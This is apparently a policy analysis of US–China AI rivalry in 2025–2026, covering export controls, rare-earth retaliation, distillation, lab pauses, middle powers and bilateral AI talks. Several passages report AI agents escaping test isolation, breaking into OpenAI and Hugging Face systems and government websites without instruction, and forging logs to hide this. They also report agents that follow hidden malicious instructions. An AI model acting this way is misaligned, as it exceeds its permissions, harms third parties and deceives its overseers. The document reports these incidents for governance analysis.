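China's own production is also uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has roughly 80% of an H100's computing power, so the planned output was equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, less than 3% of Stanford's estimate of the world total. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei's figure was only a plan. But both figures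 suggest that Huawei was still far from replacing Nvidia.

Chinese developers have complained about chip shortages for years. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, whereas American labs could devote far more of theirs to research. When DeepSeek previewed V4 that April, it warned that a lack of high-end compute limited its service.

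These complaints are fairly good evidence, because companies don't usually tell customers about their weaknesses. The companies may still exaggerate the role of the controls. Chinese labs also have less money than their American rivals, and would have had fewer chips even without the controls.

The weak demand for H200s reflects Beijing's wish to protect its own chip industry more than what the labs wanted, so it does little to contradict the evidence above. In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Washington had approved small amounts for Chinese customers but that the company had earned nothing from them yet. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told in January not to let the chips in.

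### Do the controls buy time?

The safety argument for the controls is that a larger lead gives American developers room to be careful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a version of this argument in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. He expected building AI smarter than almost all humans to take millions of chips, and thought well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them. The United States and its allies might then take a commanding lead. Another advantage of the controls is that Washington can impose them without Beijing's consent, which a treaty would require.

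This argument also depends on the controls slowing China more than they provoke it, and on American companies spending the extra time on safety. No export rule requires companies to use the time that way. Since the American labs compete mainly with one another, another six months' lead over DeepSeek may not make any of them slower or more careful.

Critics say the controls speed up the Chinese self-sufficiency they are meant to prevent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called them a failure. Nvidia would profit if they were lifted, but there is some evidence for his view. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips, and now the makers of those chips have guaranteed customers. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025.

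But Beijing wanted China to make its own chips long before the controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. It kept discouraging companies from buying the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed their sale, so lifting the controls would probably not restore China's old dependence on American chips. The controls strengthened an existing policy and gave private companies a reason to go along with it.

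Both sides could be right, because the controls may leave China short of compute for several years but also give it a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 might accept that trade-off, while someone who expects slow progress over decades would see America giving up a market for a temporary advantage. The reversals of 2025 are hard to defend on either view, because the United States showed China that it could not rely on American chips, then offered it better ones while it built replacements.

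The damage to trust is harder to measure. Sullivan presented the controls as part of a "small yard" with a "high fence", aimed at a few military technologies. Chinese officials see an attempt to hold back their whole economy, and Sullivan's remark about the largest possible lead gives that view some support. In the 2013 model of racing teams, greater hostility can cancel out the safety benefit of a longer lead. Supporters of the controls reply that China already distrusted American intentions and that selling it chips would not have changed this. But the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's careless remark about addiction offended senior Chinese leaders and contributed to Beijing's campaign against the H20.

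### China's countermeasures

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of raw materials. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, chip-making machines and many weapons. In 2023 Beijing began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, one day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory.

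In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs. Within weeks Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory because it lacked magnets. On October 9, after Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of companies already on it, Beijing announced plans to require licences even for products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would decide case by case on applications for materials used in advanced chips and in AI with possible military uses.

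China had copied the method of the American foreign direct product rule, which also covers goods made in other countries. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but three weeks later he and Xi met in South Korea, and each government suspended its latest measures for a year. ABC News still described the trade truce as fragile in November 2026.

The rare earth dispute made American export controls riskier to use. Washington had long said it would not bargain over national security, but it suspended the blacklist rule to get materials flowing. Trump's explanation of the delay over Megaspeed suggests that officials were still weighing the risk of retaliation a year later. Each cut-off also hurts China by encouraging other countries to open mines and refineries, but those take years to build, and China can use its leverage in the meantime.

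Beijing has also acted directly against American chips. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, the American memory maker. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied this, but members of Congress had proposed making chips report their location, so the suspicion wasn't absurd. That November Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Like Washington's export controls, such measures reduce the compute available to Chinese labs.

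### Copying models

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from American compute without buying or renting the chips. It costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch, but it works only while the developer has access to the stronger model.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. DeepSeek had said in 2025 that it had not trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, though web pages in its training data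 might have contained text written by AI.

Outsiders can't check the accusations properly, because only the American companies have the account records. These companies also compete with the labs they accuse and want tighter limits on them. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which is too few to explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do. Ordinary customers also generate millions of exchanges, and developers commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

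American law offers few direct remedies for distillation, which breaks the provider's terms of service but doesn't involve exporting chips or stealing weights. So far the companies have mostly defended themselves. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. Determined users can still go through resellers. If the companies succeed, the gap between American and Chinese models may widen without any new export control, as Ahmed's estimate of a nine-month lag assumes.

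### Closing the border to models

Some American politicians want to limit Chinese models as well. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI, and that June members of both parties proposed keeping it out of federal agencies. The Commerce Department could act without a new law, because it can already prohibit a foreign adversary's technology that threatens national security, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and with Chinese software for connected cars in 2025.

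DeepSeek's models raise real security concerns. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found that software agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The more familiar worry, that user data will go to China, applies to DeepSeek's app but not to an open-weight model that a company runs on its own servers.

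A ban on Chinese models would be difficult to enforce because people already have copies of the weights. The government could stop cloud companies and contractors from offering the models, but it could hardly stop a programmer from running a downloaded copy. A ban would also raise costs for the American companies that chose Chinese models because they are cheap. A narrower rule for government systems and critical infrastructure would cover the most serious risks with less disruption.

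Beijing may also limit foreign access to its AI, a step it was reportedly considering in July 2026. It already has the legal means, since in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms and other AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore.

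If China restricted its best models, it would lose some of the influence it has gained by giving them away. The limits would also keep powerful hacking tools from foreign users and stop foreign developers from building on Chinese work for free. If both governments adopted such limits, each would find it harder to examine the other's models for dangerous abilities. American testers can now download a Chinese open-weight model and run any test on it without Beijing's permission.

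## Who is counted as a player and who is left out

Washington wrote its chip rule of November 2026 to restrain Chinese companies, but a Malaysian data centre operator may also need an American licence to expand because of it. The race framing leaves that operator out because it treats the United States and China as single competitors and everyone else as a spectator. In practice, companies and agencies within each country want different things, and several other governments control something both powers need.

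### Rivals inside the United States

For an American lab, the nearest competitor is usually another American lab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Amodei is right, a lab that stopped for three months could lose its place to a domestic rival well before a Chinese lab caught up.

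Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes American AI as "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

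The US government is divided too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks with China, but doesn't control much of what Beijing would want to bargain over. The Commerce Department writes the export controls, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June. Bessent and Commerce have quarrelled in public over Megaspeed.

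Congress could also undo a bargain by passing stricter laws if Bessent offered Beijing looser controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills of this kind that Amodei supports. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to copy American limits on chip-making machines.

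Some Americans are slowing the AI industry for reasons unrelated to China. García Herrero (2026) reports in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Residents' concerns include electricity bills. They can stop a project at one site, but the developer can look for another in a different state or abroad.

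### Different aims inside China

China's leaders can overrule a ministry or a company more easily than an American president can, but they still have to reconcile competing aims. The internet regulator wants chatbots that are politically safe, while the industry ministry wants factories to adopt AI quickly. The labs want the best chips they can get, often Nvidia's, but economic planners want them to buy Chinese ones.

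Local governments compete for AI investment, sometimes more eagerly than Beijing would like. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. If China promised to limit frontier training, Beijing would have to enforce the promise on provinces that want data centres and on companies that rent chips abroad. It has strong means of enforcement, but it would still need to know what the provinces and companies were doing.

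### The companies' pauses in 2026

Two American labs held back work for short periods in autumn 2026, so competition with China left at least some room to slow down.

The background was an accident during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, although nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

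Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited this incident and AI's growing role in building its successors as reasons to slow down. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that companies would need government support for some of this. American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

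Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon endorsed the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it, according to García Herrero. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that during the pause OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

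The statements that Beaumont quotes are about safeguards and don't mention China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that, a week before the pause, Altman had said a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks but that they were worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies. On September 21, a day into the pause, OpenAI called for international standards and shared incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which includes the heading "The United States should lead". Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". This language is milder than in OpenAI's 2025 proposals to the White House.

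Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and improve the model's alignment.

Anthropic said much more about China than OpenAI did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He wanted Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei also said that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

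By Amodei's own figures, six weeks is between 12% and 23% of the American lead. If the lead is only two months, the lowest published estimate from that autumn, six weeks is more than two-thirds of it. But Anthropic delayed one training run and carried on with other research, so it lost much less than six weeks of progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of this delay and of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimates:

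| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require the longer one. Both estimates assume that the rule stays in force while AI is speeding up its own development. A waiting period has more effect than delaying a training run because it slows every step at which one model helps build the next. The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low.

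One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would probably speak out if the delay were a sham. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to tell whether it was, but outsiders can't. A third suggested that Anthropic was able to wait because American companies had made it harder for Chinese labs to copy their models. If so, the delay is some evidence that a secure lead allows caution.

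The pauses show that companies can slow part of frontier AI development without either government's consent. Trump had posted that he wanted AI "exactly where it is", and Xi did not agree to a slowdown when they met that September. But both pauses were too short to show whether a lab would accept a delay that meant losing first place.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. According to García Herrero, Beijing objected because Amodei had combined the proposed slowdown with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, so a pause that also bound China would have preserved America's lead. China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States and expects its position to improve.

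American critics objected as well. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei warns of a Chinese lead without showing how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, mocks him for telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Nobody elected Amodei to conduct foreign policy, but Chinese officials have reason to study his essays because his company's decisions affect how fast frontier AI advances.

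### Choke points, hosts and markets

Governments outside the two countries have some control over the supply of chips, the places where those chips run and the markets where companies sell models.

| Actor | Lever | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chip factories | Dependence on American arms |
| Netherlands | Chip-making machines | American parts and Chinese retaliation |
| Gulf states | Energy, land and capital | American licences for chips |
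| South-East Asia | Data centres and customs checks | American licences for chips |
| European Union | Law and a large market | Few frontier developers of its own |
| India and the wider Global South | Users and votes | Little compute |

Taiwan could in theory halt frontier AI development in both countries by stopping TSMC's chip exports. It already uses this power against China, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted customers. It could hardly do the same to the United States, which supplies most of its weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing recognises Taiwan as a state, so it would probably be excluded from talks about the chips it makes. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which will slowly reduce Taiwan's leverage.

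The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. The government has limited freedom to defy Washington because the machines contain American parts and therefore fall under American export rules. Defying Beijing also carries economic risks. China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly of older machines. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch suspended their order.

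The Gulf states have cheap energy and a lot of money. Abu Dhabi is building a data centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and OpenAI is among its first users. State-backed Gulf funds own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. But the campus is of little use without American chips, and Washington controls their export. In November 2025 it allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, and it can refuse future requests.

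South-East Asian governments also decide how closely to watch the chips in their territory. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips. If its customs officers ignore violations, chips get past American export controls. But Washington has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with further licence requirements, which could leave their new data centres without chips.

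Outside the United States and China, the European Union has the broadest legal power over frontier models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Few companies want to give up a market of about 450 million people, but a developer can launch late in Europe or stay away. The EU's AI Act also exempts military systems and most research on models that are not yet on the market. A lab in California could therefore use a dangerous model to build that model's successor before European rules on market release applied.

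India and other developing countries matter to both powers as customers. García Herrero reports that American models' share of tokens on the model-switching service OpenRouter fell from about 70% to 30% in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers in poorer countries can therefore choose their supplier, but they have no say over what it trains next. In late 2025, India's national AI programme had about 38,000 chips for researchers and start-ups. Even if all were H100s, they would be about 0.2% of Stanford's estimate of the world's AI compute. The main bloc of developing countries has 134 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can't bind the two powers to limit their models.

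### The "N-2 problem"

García Herrero's "N-2" means every country except the United States and China. In September 2026 Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by two months, promised to meet again and agreed on the AI incident channel. Other countries had no part in the talks. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had endorsed slower AI development the week before, and eight EU members had backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. García Herrero thinks neither step affected the summit.

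The complaint is that the countries left out would also bear the harm. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That would hurt hospitals and banks in Brazil or Kenya as much as American ones, but a channel between Washington and Beijing would give the Brazilian and Kenyan governments no right to a warning.

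García Herrero expects the world to split into an American club for allies and a Chinese one for the Global South, while Brussels enforces "a customs regime for other people's technology". This somewhat underrates Europe because it leaves out ASML. But the Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, so the European Commission can't easily use them to bargain for a part in negotiations.

Ordinary people have even less say than small governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the labs and national governments. Such an assembly could give a slowdown more legitimacy than a chief executive's essay can, but it would still need governments to carry out its decisions.

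### Countries that broker between the blocs

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more hopeful about some middle powers. Tran calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", meaning countries with enough technical ability to matter and enough freedom to deal with both sides. If both sides trusted it, such a country could audit or certify AI systems for Washington and Beijing when they can't verify each other's claims. Verification is hard because even developers can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and because companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep what they know secret.

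Tran identifies three strategies. The first is to delay commitments and keep options open. Singapore, for example, hosts the large American cloud companies, but its national AI programme built a regional language model on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. Another is selective alignment, in which a country sides with one power only on some matters. India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in February 2026 but remains a member of the BRICS group alongside China.

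Tran's third strategy, normative intermediation, means translating between systems of rules and helping to write common ones. In April 2025, Singapore brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. The success was modest because scientists can agree on research topics without revealing a model or accepting a limit.

A broker that certified frontier models would need far more trust. Each power would have to let foreign inspectors near its most valuable secrets and believe that the other could not pressure those inspectors. Washington gave Beijing a reason to doubt this in November 2026, when it began to require licences for sending advanced chips to Singapore. South Korea is vulnerable to pressure from both powers, because Samsung and SK Hynix run memory factories in China and need American permission to equip them.

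### Acting together

Middle powers would be harder to pressure if they acted as a group. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to do so. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that none of them would have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

In theory, such a group could be powerful. The Netherlands and Japan supply essential chip-making machines, South Korea makes most of the fast memory for AI chips, and Taiwan makes the processors. If all four refused to supply any developer that ignored agreed safety rules, neither the United States nor China could replace them for years. The European Union, Britain, Canada and India could also set conditions for selling models in their markets.

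An embargo on the United States and China would be difficult because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all depend on American military protection, and each supplier would gain from selling while the others held back. The two powers also own millions of chips that would keep working after an embargo began. A coalition would be more likely to succeed with smaller demands, such as a right to receive incident warnings or to test models before their release. Its members could grant market access in return, and neither power would have to give up its lead.

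### The case for concentrating on two

Many people who want a slowdown think diplomats should concentrate on Washington and Beijing, because US and Chinese companies make nearly all frontier models and only their governments can order them to stop. A European ban would close one market to these companies, and a Dutch embargo on chipmaking equipment would delay the next generation of chips, but training could continue on existing chips.

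Lifland believes making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the United States would probably need a deal with China. The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

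Talks between two governments also involve fewer vetoes and side issues. The Americans and Soviets negotiated the 1972 missile limits without their allies. Waiting for 193 countries to agree could take longer than AI companies need to produce several generations of models.

The United States and China could not sustain a long pause in AI development alone. Chinese labs train some of their best models on hardware in other countries, so inspectors would need those countries' permission. A longer pause would also give developers in places like Paris or Abu Dhabi more time to catch up, perhaps with the help of researchers who had left the paused labs.

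The superpowers faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1967 Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop their spread. The treaty could work only if other countries gave up the bomb, and in return they were promised peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. India called the bargain discriminatory, refused to sign, and exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

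## US–China government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders or senior officials discussed AI on seven main occasions. They agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises are not binding under international law and do not limit what companies may train or release.

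| Meeting | At the table | Commitment on AI | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 15, 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Hold government talks on AI risks | Separate American and Chinese summaries |
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | White House and State Department officials; Chinese foreign ministry and other agencies | Interest in further talks | Separate summaries |
| Lima, November 16, 2024 | Biden and Xi | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate summaries that agree on this point |
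| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi | Hold a government dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry statement; American television interviews |
| New York, September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng | No published commitment | Chinese commerce ministry briefing |
| Washington, September 24–25, 2026 | Trump and Xi | Hold a continuing dialogue and set up an incident channel | White House fact sheet; Chinese government statement |
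| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi | Involve humans in major military decisions, according to Bessent | Bessent's television interview |

Each government published its own account of these meetings, and there is no signed joint text on AI.

### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The White House said afterwards that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and Beijing listed such talks among the meeting's results. Shortly before the summit, the South China Morning Post had reported that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command systems and autonomous weapons, but neither government announced such a pledge.

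Officials took six months to arrange the first session, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including chip controls. Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars the same day.

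In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations in Geneva. They say the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. This is probably only part of the explanation. Chhabra and Center were policy specialists, not engineers, and China's technology agencies also attended. The two governments also wanted different things, which better-matched delegations would not have changed. Geopolitechs thinks Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of safety and misuse.

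During the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is one of the most specific promises in the series and the best documented, because the Chinese summary also included it. But it covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the use of AI in early-warning systems, target selection or advice to a president. A false alarm from an AI system could still lead a person to order a launch without either country breaking the promise.

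MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its own restraint conditional on the other's. Each already had good reasons to keep humans in control of the decision, so the promise required little sacrifice and no inspectors. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that the two governments could agree to give up something they wanted.

### How the talks restarted in 2026

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in AI safety talks and concentrated on chips. MacCarthy and Schonander say this changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model known for its skill at hacking. In May, Trump became the first American president to visit China since 2017.

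China gave the first official word of a new dialogue on May 19, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced one at that point. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Liu thought the ambiguity suited both governments.

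Bessent and Trump described the AI talks differently on television. Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were possible but hard to propose "when we are competing with each other".

*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report based largely on anonymous sources, describes each government's aims and concerns in early September. The Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and suggested that labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information. They also wanted to complain about distillation, and feared a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Chinese officials saw the talks as a major result for the coming summit. According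 to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, they doubted that the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Mark's blog post *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (2026) places the talks with He Lifeng in New York. Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using that mechanism gave AI a regular place in the diplomatic calendar, but it also made tariff negotiators responsible for the subject.

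### What each government announced in Washington

When Trump met Xi at the White House on September 24, Xi called for AI safeguards and Trump resisted new curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The White House published its list of results late on September 25, and the Chinese government published its own on September 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost the same except for the wording below.

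| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House presented the new name as agreed. In an answer to reporters published on China.com.cn (2026), China's foreign ministry respected the American wording but added that all parties could discuss the matter and "seek consensus", implying that there was none yet. The difference in dates is more substantive, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one.

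Both texts describe the dialogue as a place to exchange views, with no power to set rules. On November 10 Bessent described the plan more fully to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the talks should also prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

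It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there, but there is no clear public record of a separate session with delegations, an agenda and results. The two governments could count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, because they never defined what would qualify as one.

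The incident channel still seems to be a plan. On November 11 Phoenix TV (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported that the American side hoped to build it with China. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. By early December there was no public sign that anyone had tested or used it.

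A crisis line helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though their ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in Washington the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI accident looked like an attack.

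### When an AI agent breaks into a computer abroad

The July 2026 accident at OpenAI is an example of what an incident channel would have to handle. Chen reported that nearly 700 agents escaped from a test, broke into Hugging Face's systems and forged logs to try to hide their activity. OpenAI and outside researchers published those details in late August, weeks after the accident.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) adds that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, helped contain the agents. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Reuters also found that another swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. So an American company's agents had already caused trouble in another country, though not in China.

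Suppose the agents had broken into a university's computers in Hangzhou instead of Hugging Face's. Engineers there would see a skilled, coordinated intrusion from computers in the United States, with false entries in the logs. It would look a lot like an American intelligence operation. They would tell the Chinese authorities, who might disconnect important systems, publicly accuse Washington or order a cyberattack in return.

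OpenAI might not yet know that anything was wrong. Once it did, it would have to decide whom to tell in the American government. California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and its definition may not include a break-in that injures nobody. American officials would then have to judge whether the case was serious enough for a warning and find the right person in Beijing. The American government can't warn China until it learns of the problem itself, so the channel depends on reporting rules inside each country.

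An agent that escaped from a Chinese lab would cause the same difficulty with the countries' roles reversed. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, the model's developer might not know who had started the agent, and neither government could say much at first.

A useful notice would answer the questions that the victim needs answered in the first few hours:

| What the notice should contain | What OpenAI's case would have supplied |
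|---|---|
| The model and who was running it | Agents built on OpenAI models, during OpenAI's own tests |
| When the incident began and whether it has stopped | July 2026, with the time of containment |
| The systems the agents reached | OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face |
| Whether anyone ordered the intrusion | Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face |
| How to recognise and stop the agents | Technical traces, with a warning about the forged logs |
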